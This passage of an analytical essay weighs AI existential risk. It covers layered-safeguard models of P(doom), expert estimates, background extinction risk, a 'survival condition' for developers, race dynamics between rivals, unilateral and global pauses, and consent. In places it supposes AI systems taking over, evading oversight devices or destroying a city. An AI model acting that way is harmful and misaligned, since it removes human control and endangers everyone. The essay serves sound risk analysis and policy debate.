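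They use the model to argue that the overall risk is at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will hold still has to give the other two layers a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%. They find the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable given how many problems each layer faces. The argument doesn't yield a narrow range, though. A person who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding gets a P(doom) anywhere from 32% to 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues put the lower figure at about 24%, which looks like a slip, since $0.75^4 \approx 32\%$.)

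### What happens when the layers depend on each other

The formula is correct only if each failure rate assumes that the earlier layers have failed. It is easy to forget this and estimate each layer separately. Suppose there is an even chance that AI safety is a hard problem, in which case each layer fails 90% of the time, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each fails 10% of the time. Any single layer then fails 50% of the time. Multiplying four such figures gives 6%, but the true risk is

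$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 \approx 33\%.$$

The risk is five times higher because one failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Once the first layer has failed, the chance that the second fails rises from 50% to 82%. If the layers always failed together, the risk would be 50%.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges to good AI goals and to human oversight overlap. For example, AI systems that conflict with humanity over resources will also be harder to control. So anyone who uses 50% for both layers should be able to explain why oversight would still have an even chance of working after the goals layer had failed.

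Layers can also work against each other. In an example from the paper, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, governments don't ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Better oversight makes a ban less likely in this example, so an estimate that raises the chance of oversight working without lowering the chance of a ban would overstate the gain.

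Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks the model leaves out important dangers. It doesn't count a future in which people survive and stay free but live extremely bad lives, perhaps because AI systems take most of the resources, though she thinks this would be easy to add. Her more serious objection is that one successful layer may not be enough. If AI does its damage gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a scientific barrier to more powerful AI wouldn't remove the danger from the many ordinary systems already in use. She compares this gradual damage to a financial crisis, which can follow a long, unnoticed loss of resilience in the banking system.

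This objection makes a large difference to the strong optimist's estimate. If any one of four layers is enough, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the risk is one in ten thousand. If all four must hold, the risk is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$. Vredenburgh doesn't claim that every danger has this structure, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. But people who agree on how reliable each safeguard is can still disagree widely about the total risk.

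### What individual experts are predicting

In 2026 many AI researchers publicly gave estimates. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave one of the most carefully qualified in lectures he published with Wiblin. He put the risk of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers took the quickest and easiest route to advanced systems. He hopes the actual risk is much lower, because he expects nobody to follow the very fastest path, but he thinks it remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, for which he gave no number.

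Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but he doesn't equate takeover with extinction. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, loss of political control alone doesn't count as doom if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, so Christiano's 50% estimate would be somewhat lower on their definition.

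Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also compares the odds to a coin toss, but he means the odds of extinction, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He gave this estimate when Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative, since it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

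Nate Soares of MIRI puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. He also says that catastrophe isn't inevitable and asks governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. He argues in his book that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so the chance of survival he allows presumably comes mostly from cases where nobody builds it within the decade. His estimate of the risk if a project goes ahead would then be much higher than 50%.

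| Who | Event | Deadline | Policy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | None given | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | None given | About 50% |
| Soares | Extinction | 10 years | None given | Over 50% |
| Hinton | Extinction | 10 years | None given | About 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | None given | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | None given | At least 10% |

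Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had earlier put the risk at 10% to 20% over a few decades, which he called a gut feeling. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure as a personal view about future systems. He considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

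Of these six estimates, only Christiano's is presented with a policy, and none is presented with a figure for the chance of survival without AI. Soares's figure covers ten years, while Irving's could cover a century, so the two may agree less than they seem to.

### Estimating the risk without AI

The evidence about background risk is best for natural disasters. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. At 0.1% per century it would be about 14%. The natural risk is therefore probably no more than a few tenths of a percent per century. (One complication is that if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to notice, so a record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks.)

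The record for nuclear war is only about 80 years long. If the chance of a full-scale war were 1% a year, we would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one so far, so the record is also consistent with a much higher or lower risk. It also doesn't show whether such a war would end humanity. RAND, a research institute, concluded in 2025 that it wouldn't, because the world has too few usable warheads.

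Engineered pandemics and technologies that don't exist yet have no comparable record. They account for nearly all of Ord's 8% estimate for this century, which is one philosopher's considered judgment. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Subtracting their figures for AI leaves about 0.6% and 3%, but this method is rough because the medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total.

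| Source of estimate | Background risk per year | Survival over a century without AI | Does a project with a 5% transition risk pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | About 0.008% | 99.2% | No |
| Experts, 2022 | About 0.04% | 96% | No |
| Ord | About 0.08% | 92% | Yes |

Part of the tenfold gap arises because Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse, while the tournament figures cover only extinction. But the gap is large enough to determine whether the project passes, even if everyone agrees about AI. A company could therefore do flawless research on its own model and still be unable to show that building it improves humanity's odds.

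### Whether these numbers mean anything

In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm who are sceptical of P(doom) altogether. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but their work on climate and nuclear power taught them to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They argue that people have extrapolated from incidents in tests that deliberately pushed models to their limits, and that focusing on far-fetched routes to extinction diverts attention from more likely misuses of AI.

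The essay's best example is RAND's analysis of extinction. RAND rules out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few warheads, but considers extinction through climate manipulation plausible because AI might secretly produce huge quantities of greenhouse gases. The essay's criticism is that an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could presumably make more warheads too. This criticism is fair, and it shows how easily the conclusion can depend on which abilities an analyst imagines.

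There is also reason to distrust the agreement around 10%. Hinton, Hubinger, Nanda and the median AI researcher all gave figures at or just above it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and they gave about the same figure. The paper warns that these answers are not independent judgments, because the models probably reflect published expert polls and their developers' training choices. People read those polls too, so their estimates may not be independent either. Ten percent is also a convenient round number for someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but wants others to take it seriously.

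Defenders of these estimates can reply that a number may be meaningful without being well supported. If someone says 10%, they mean that they are as confident of the event as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls. That claim affects what they should do, and other people can dispute it. Christiano claims no more than this for his own figure. He says nobody has a quantitative model or a reference class (a set of similar past cases) for AI takeover, and any number is a subjective opinion.

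Someone who refuses to estimate the risk but calls an extinction scenario "far-fetched" is still judging its probability to be low, and that judgment needs support just as a high estimate does. Carlsmith tries to follow the essay's advice to examine the pathways to catastrophe, as do Cappelen and colleagues. Critics can then say which step seems wrong. RAND's analysts, for instance, argue that AI would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction and that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond, according to IBTimes UK.

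One of Hanania's readers offers a more practical defence, arguing that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same policy of reducing the risk by several orders of magnitude. This seems right when the question is whether to take AI safety seriously. But the difference matters for the survival condition, because against a background risk of 9.5%, a project with a 2% transition risk passes easily and one with a 17% risk fails badly.

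The figures show that a large share of researchers don't consider the danger negligible, which is also how Portfolio interprets the AI Impacts survey. But they aren't good enough to settle comparisons in which a few percentage points matter.

### When the ranges overlap

Suppose that after reviewing all the evidence, a regulator concludes that the chance of existential catastrophe this century is between 2% and 20% if a developer builds advanced AI and between 1% and 10% if nobody does. These ranges are hypothetical but no wider than the real disagreements. Building it could lower the risk by up to eight percentage points, if the true figures are 2% and 10%, or raise it by up to 19 points, if they are 20% and 1%.

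The estimated risk is 2% to 20% from building and 1% to 10% from not building. Because these ranges overlap, the same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove that the project lowers the chance of survival, they have to show that even the lowest risk from building (2%) is higher than the highest risk from not building (10%). They can't, so the project goes ahead. If the developer must prove that the project raises the chance of survival, it has to show that even the highest risk from building (20%) is lower than the lowest risk from not building (1%). It can't do that either, so the project stops.

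Better evidence about the project may not help the developer much. If excellent safety tests narrowed the estimated risk of building to between 2% and 5%, the developer would still fail, because the risk without AI might be only 1% and the developer would have to show that its own risk was lower. On this strict reading, the survival condition becomes an absolute cap set by the lowest believable estimate of the risk without AI, and the safeguards that developers have offered to demonstrate would not raise it.

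The regulator could use a weaker standard and ask only whether building is more likely than not to improve survival. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two risks are independent, building is safer about 20% of the time. Its average risk is 11%, compared with 5.5% for not building. The developer therefore fails this test too, but because of the estimates rather than the burden of proof.

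The two risks may not be independent, however, because both depend partly on how well governments handle dangerous technology. Suppose the risk is 2% with building and 1% without it in a well-run world, and 20% and 10% in a badly run one. Building then doubles the risk in both worlds, even though the ranges overlap as much as before. A regulator should therefore ask each expert for both numbers and compare each expert's pair, instead of collecting two separate ranges.

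Even wide ranges of estimates can be enough to decide whether to wait another year. A background risk of 10% a century is about 0.105% a year. If the transition risk is only 2%, the bottom of its range, safety work that cuts it by a fifth in a year removes 0.4 percentage points, about four times the background risk added by waiting. Waiting is better for every pair of values in the two ranges as long as safety work removes more than about 5.2% of the transition risk a year and nobody else builds advanced AI in the meantime.

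The developer and its critics could then look for evidence on that rate instead of arguing about P(doom). They might still disagree. Gan's estimate of 64% a year is far above the threshold, but McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year, starting from 50%, is a rate of only 2%. At that rate, waiting a year would still be better if the transition risk were 20%, but slightly worse if the transition risk were 2% and background risk were at the top of its range.

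## Applying the condition when rivals may build first

Waiting another year for safety work helps only if nobody else builds advanced AI in the meantime. A developer that expects a rival to build it can argue that its own restraint wouldn't protect anyone, and that humanity is safer if the more careful company builds it first. That may well be true, but the rival can make the same argument, and then each company meets the comparative clause of the survival condition by pointing to the risk that the other will build first.

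### Two developers who both pass

Suppose two companies, A and B, could each build superintelligence within the next ten years, and the first to succeed stops the other from adding any further danger. Each thinks it is the more careful:

| Who builds first | Risk of catastrophe, according to A | Risk of catastrophe, according to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 8% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

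A compares a 92% chance of survival if it wins the race with a 90% chance if B wins, and concludes that its project improves humanity's odds. B reaches the same conclusion about its own project. Yet both agree that the chance would be 99% if neither built, so by either company's estimates the race lowers it by at least seven percentage points.

Companies that hold back now could still build later. The 1% is roughly the background risk over ten years at 0.1% a year. If both companies spent those years on safety work that cut the risk from building by a fifth each year, A's 8% would fall to about 0.9%. The total risk, including the background risk during the wait, would be under 2%.

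At most one of the companies can be right about which is safer. A regulator who thought them equally likely to be right would put the risk at 9% whichever company built first, so neither project would improve on the other. A company's low opinion of its rival is therefore not enough to credibly show a gain.

The test against a rival also sets no upper limit on the risk. A would pass even if the risk were 95% with A and 96% with B.

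### Which baseline a developer may use

The baseline should be what would happen if the developer stood aside, and A can't simply assume that B would then build. Let $q$ be the chance that B builds if A doesn't. By A's estimates, the risk on the baseline, in percent, is

$$10q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 9q.$$

A's project carries an 8% risk, so it passes only if $q$ is above 7/9, or about 78%.

A also has to use the probability that B will build if A stops, because the baseline is a world in which A has stopped. Suppose B is 95% likely to build if A keeps going but only 60% likely if A publicly stops, because B is partly driven by fear of losing to A. The 60% figure gives a baseline risk of 6.4%, so A fails the condition. If A used the 95% figure, it would put the baseline risk at about 9.6% and wrongly conclude that it passes. A's belief that B will almost certainly build would then be self-fulfilling,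 because A would keep going and so keep B's probability of building at 95%.

Competition can also change the risk of A's own project. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, because the odds depend on how people build it. Likewise, if A's 8% risk depends on a final year of safety work that cuts the risk by a fifth, and the race makes A skip that year, the risk is 10% and A is no safer than B.

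A might also enter the race and lose. Suppose its entry makes B hurry, raising B's risk from 10% to 12%, and each company has an even chance of winning. The average risk is then 10%, the same as if A had left B to build alone.

A developer can reply that its presence makes rivals more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. thezvi thinks this usually does good, but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, A could get much of the benefit without trying to build first.

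The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A can't choose "neither builds" because it doesn't control B. A government with authority over both companies can, so it shouldn't license A on the grounds that B would otherwise build. Two governments that could reach an enforceable agreement are in a similar position. Companies are somewhere in between, since they can't command each other but can negotiate and support common rules. A company that cites its rival's recklessness while lobbying against rules that would restrain the rival is relying on a baseline it helped create.

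### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this description may make the problem look harder than it is. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity.

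In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor will rush, the country has a reason to rush too, because winning gives it a lower risk and a world order it prefers. If the competitor will hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which can easily outweigh the benefits of winning.

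To see when it does, suppose the country values survival under its own leadership at 100, under a shared order at 75 and under its competitor's leadership at 50. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Competitor holds back | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

The country does best by copying its competitor. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. With these numbers, the country should hold back if it thinks its competitor is more than 46% likely to do the same. Two countries could therefore end up both racing or both holding back, depending on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith warns that leaders who treat the other side's defection as obvious may cause it.

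Hatred of the competitor can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If a country always values the shared order at the average of its own leadership and its competitor's, it should rush whatever its competitor does once it values the competitor's leadership at less than about 11. A country that cared only about survival wouldn't be tempted to break a truce, since rushing would lower its chance of survival from 90% to 50%. Likewise, A and B would both hold back if each followed the survival condition and was confident that the other did too.

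Carlsmith also describes a case in which holding back is best whatever the competitor does. This can arise if each side's system adds its own risk. Suppose A and B both launch, and neither system protects against the other. If their failures are independent, the risk is $1 - 0.92 \times 0.90 = 17.2\%$, compared with 10% if B launches alone. A's case for building therefore depends on the first system removing the danger from the second.

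Real competitors may be harder to deal with than the players in either game. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless of what others do, and it won't want an agreement. Evidence that convinces it of the risk is then more useful than a promise to hold back.

### Stopping before a rival does

A developer can hold back on its own in two ways. In Carlsmith's terms, it can "burn a lead" by spending the time it is ahead on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A developer with a six-month lead can hold back for at most six months before it loses that lead. Dropping out lasts longer but leaves the danger from everyone still racing, although the company can still publish safety research that its rivals can use.

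The blogger Scott Alexander argues against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), which means campaigning for companies and countries to stop developing advanced AI whatever their rivals do. As thezvi summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on how safely companies build without one. He argues that telling the companies most worried about safety to drop out makes development without a pause more dangerous. thezvi disagrees, and holds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

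Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander criticizes a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

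The right to resume makes a large difference. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of survival with a global pause. Without one, the chance is 80% if the careful company keeps building and 75% if it has left for good. If there is a 10% chance of a global pause while the company keeps building, the overall chance of survival is 81.5%. Leaving for good would improve on that only if it raised the chance of a global pause to about 33%. If the company could instead resume after a failed pause, with the chance of survival then at 79% rather than 80%, raising the chance of a global pause to 16% would be enough.

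These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how Alexander could be right about leaving permanently and wrong about pausing conditionally. Irving concedes that a company pausing conditionally must judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are following, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Countries could try the same approach. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland wants the United States to resume, as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

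Supporters of a pause also dispute the premise that China will build whatever happens. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk, and that giving up on international policy prematurely is "a loser attitude". His remarks are not evidence that China would sign an agreement. But A needed to be 78% sure of what B would do, and a government that has never seriously offered China an agreement can hardly be that confident that China would refuse one.

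### What developers have promised and critics have proposed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge did not mention rivals. Version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This rule is reasonable for a company whose rival will certainly build. But if A and B were level and both adopted it, neither would pause, however dangerous their systems became.

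Amodei's essays rely on a similar comparison. In September, he warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian governments, but he also thought rushing was reckless. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his three-step proposal for getting everyone to slow down. First, companies would host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on capability growth, perhaps with exemptions from competition law. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement, particularly with China, that dealt with the risk of secret cheating.

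Amodei's November essay includes a promise that sounds stricter than Anthropic's policy. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he rejects a pause because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He makes no exception for rivals, yet in the same sentence he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic would have to give up one of those commitments if it lost its confidence in safe development while such a state was close to building AI.

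Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. Besides delaying its next model's initial training by six weeks, it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model to research the next one's capabilities. It has moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

The six-week delay may achieve less than its length suggests, because other research continues. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout the transition to advanced AI would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days, would postpone it by about two months, though Lifland stresses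 that this estimate is highly uncertain. If he is roughly right, none of these measures would come close to the years of waiting that are best for humanity in the timing models.

OpenAI called in September for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to go ahead. In November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it called for both safeguards at each capability threshold and "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. But its promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control doesn't depend on what those companies do, and it thinks every leading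 developer should make the same promise.

Meta has been vaguer. Its chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that the industry probably needs to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. According to Common Dreams, Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or stop.

In July, 1,224 people at leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. They recommend preparing with measures that would do little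 harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. These tools would help with the problem that A and B face, because a company can make its restraint conditional on a rival's only if it can check what the rival is doing.

Other proposals would ban superintelligence first and allow exceptions later, if at all. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. While Sanders was drafting a ban, Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reported that the ban would include 20-year prison sentences.

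MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom thinks they favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

| Proposal | What it tests | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.0 | Safeguards, but a pause depends on the lead over rivals | Anthropic |
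| Amodei's proposed laws | Absolute standard: adequate safety at each capability threshold | Government agencies and licensed evaluators |
| OpenAI's November statement | Absolute standard: sufficient safeguards and human control | Not settled |
| Employees' letter | Neither | Nobody yet |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Absolute standard: safety, control and public support | Scientists and the public |
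| Sanders and Casar's bill | Absolute ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until rules exist | Congress and a new federal agency |
| MIRI's halt | Absolute ban | Governments, by treaty |

Absolute standards prevent A and B from each citing the other's 10% risk to justify building. If both had to show a risk below 2%, both would fail. But a company that adopts such a standard alone may leave a worse rival to build the AI. The standards therefore work best when they apply to everyone, as they would under most of the proposals in the table.

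Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about achieving this within one country. Companies already need detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight. It seems reasonable to require at least as much of a company that might kill everyone, and to make it illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified the system.

Agreements between countries are harder, partly because governments can monitor large stocks of computer chips more easily than research into algorithms. Carlsmith explains that as algorithms improve, any chips outside an agreement become more dangerous. An agreement that does more than halt development also needs a way to approve safe systems. Inspectors may not be able to evaluate a system without learning its secrets, which countries that don't trust each other would find hard to accept.

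### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom's models of the best launch date treat the date as if somebody could simply choose it. In a section on the "theory of second best", Bostrom drops that assumption. An ideal pause might be unavailable, and the attempt to get one could leave people worse off than no attempt at all. He lists fourteen ways this could happen, which fall into six groups:

| What goes wrong | How it could happen |
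|---|---|
| People stop listening to warnings | A pause comes too early and seems pointless, or calls for one fail and no catastrophe follows |
| Dangerous work moves | It goes underground, to less scrupulous developers or to less cooperative states, or into the military through a national security exemption |
| Conflict grows | Campaigning draws attention to AI's strategic value, countries cheat on an agreement or accuse others of cheating, or a recession makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources |
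| Politics and regulation get worse | Rules create paperwork without safety, some campaigners turn violent, companies close ranks against safety researchers, or enforcement leads towards totalitarian control |
| The wait adds danger | Existing hazards continue without help from better AI, or hardware and algorithms keep improving so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends |
| The pause never ends | A short moratorium hardens into a permanent ban |

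Bostrom calls these outcomes "quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. He acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. The list is therefore a reason to design a pause carefully, but we can't infer from it whether a typical pause would raise or lower the chance of survival. Reducing one problem can also worsen another. For example, strict enforcement makes it harder to move work elsewhere but increases the danger of totalitarian control.

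The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control and a ban that continues after it is no longer needed. Bostrom says that rules allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that regulators may struggle to write precise enough criteria. The survival condition is a rule of this kind, so it faces the same difficulty.

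An international prohibition with effective inspections could prevent some of the military risks, but it also has the highest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Such an agreement would let A and B each verify what the other was doing instead of guessing.

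Bostrom favours a short pause late rather than early in development, but *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that nobody can stop AI at the precise moment when it becomes important, because stopping takes time. It also argues that a successful pause now would make a later one more likely by showing that pauses are possible.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* adds that the economic incentive to continue would be much greater by then. AI that can speed up safety research could probably speed up capability research even more, since capability progress is easier to measure. A pause would also be harder to enforce if someone in a garage could use AI to do work that once needed a team of PhDs.

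Paul Christiano has a further reason to doubt a late pause. According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance someone would leak or steal it. In the two-company example, A could finish first, stop to run tests and find that B had launched a stolen copy. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance needed to slow down later. This seems a good answer to Bostrom's worry about timing, because using an early slowdown to improve security would make a late pause easier to maintain.

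### Whether this is the best chance to build

Some opponents of a pause fear that humanity would never start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post published on 30 November, makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Two forces drive AI progress, which are rising investment and Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips).
2. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped.
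3. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter", leaving only Moore's law.
4. Never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk.
5. If humanity is going to build it, now may be the best chance.

The second and third steps are plausible. Companies have committed huge sums because they expect fast progress, and a legal halt could frighten investors for years. But an AI winter would only delay development, whereas the fourth step is about never building. If Moore's law continues, AI should eventually become affordable again even without an investment boom.

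A long delay need not be bad for humanity, since even a fifty-year wait was about as safe as building now in the worked example. A permanent ban would be worse. In that example, the chance of survival is 95% for building now, 98.5% for waiting ten years and 90.5% for never building. A planned ten-year pause is therefore better than building now unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above about 43%.

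People now alive have more to lose from a permanent ban. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, their best plan is to wait 7.3 years, which gives them 1,059 expected years of life compared with 700 for an immediate launch. They should still accept the pause unless it has more than about a 35% chance of becoming permanent. If the risk is only 5%, launching at once is already best under Bostrom's rule, and the danger of a permanent ban is one more reason to do so.

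Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the chance of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares the worry to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it, and there is no reason to assume they will be less able to make good decisions later. She gives no figure, but she only needs the chance to be below the thresholds of 35% or 43%.

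People could keep postponing superintelligence even if they never forgot about it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Each generation of leaders might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and then be replaced by another with its own reasons for delay. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing. A moratorium that ended only when someone proved a system safe could also last indefinitely if no such proof were possible. Governments could reduce these dangers by giving a pause an expiry date and requiring a new decision to extend it.

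An AI winter could do more damage by ending safety work. AI companies do much of that work with money from the same investors. In the worked example, a ten-year wait without any safety progress is slightly worse for humanity than building now. A government that imposed a pause would therefore need to fund safety research itself or make sure companies could still afford it.

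## Objections to letting survival alone decide

Letting survival alone decide involves two claims, which face different objections. The first is that a project is permissible if it raises humanity's chance of survival. People object to this on grounds of consent, fairness and the quality of the future. For example, such a project could go ahead against the wishes of most of the people it endangered. The second claim is that failing to raise the chance of survival is enough to forbid a project. People object that this would deprive them of the benefits of AI, since even a well-funded pause that improved humanity's odds would leave some people to die of diseases that AI might have cured.

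The survival condition only forbids projects, so someone who rejects the claim about permitting can keep the condition and add further requirements. Someone who rejects the claim about forbidding has to weaken or drop the condition, because adding requirements only makes the rule stricter.

### Asking the people at risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first. Häggström complains that Sam Altman had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether OpenAI could risk their lives by releasing GPT-5.

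The jump would fail the survival condition anyway, because the passengers are safer waiting. But suppose a fire is spreading towards the queue of cars, so that staying carries a 5% chance of death and jumping still only 1%. If there is time, the driver should still ask the passengers, because the decision is theirs even if his figures are right. They might doubt his estimates, or prefer to get out and run.

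Doctors get each patient's informed consent, but Häggström doesn't think we can simply extend that practice to technologies that affect everyone. He cites the philosopher Hansson, who argues that giving everyone a veto would block every large project, but that without a veto people can't opt out, so we shouldn't call the result informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

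A majority of the world's people is more than four billion. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short. Voters would also need to know how much risk they were approving, but expert estimates range from under 1% to over 50%.

They would also have to approve the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model, because after 35 releases at 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

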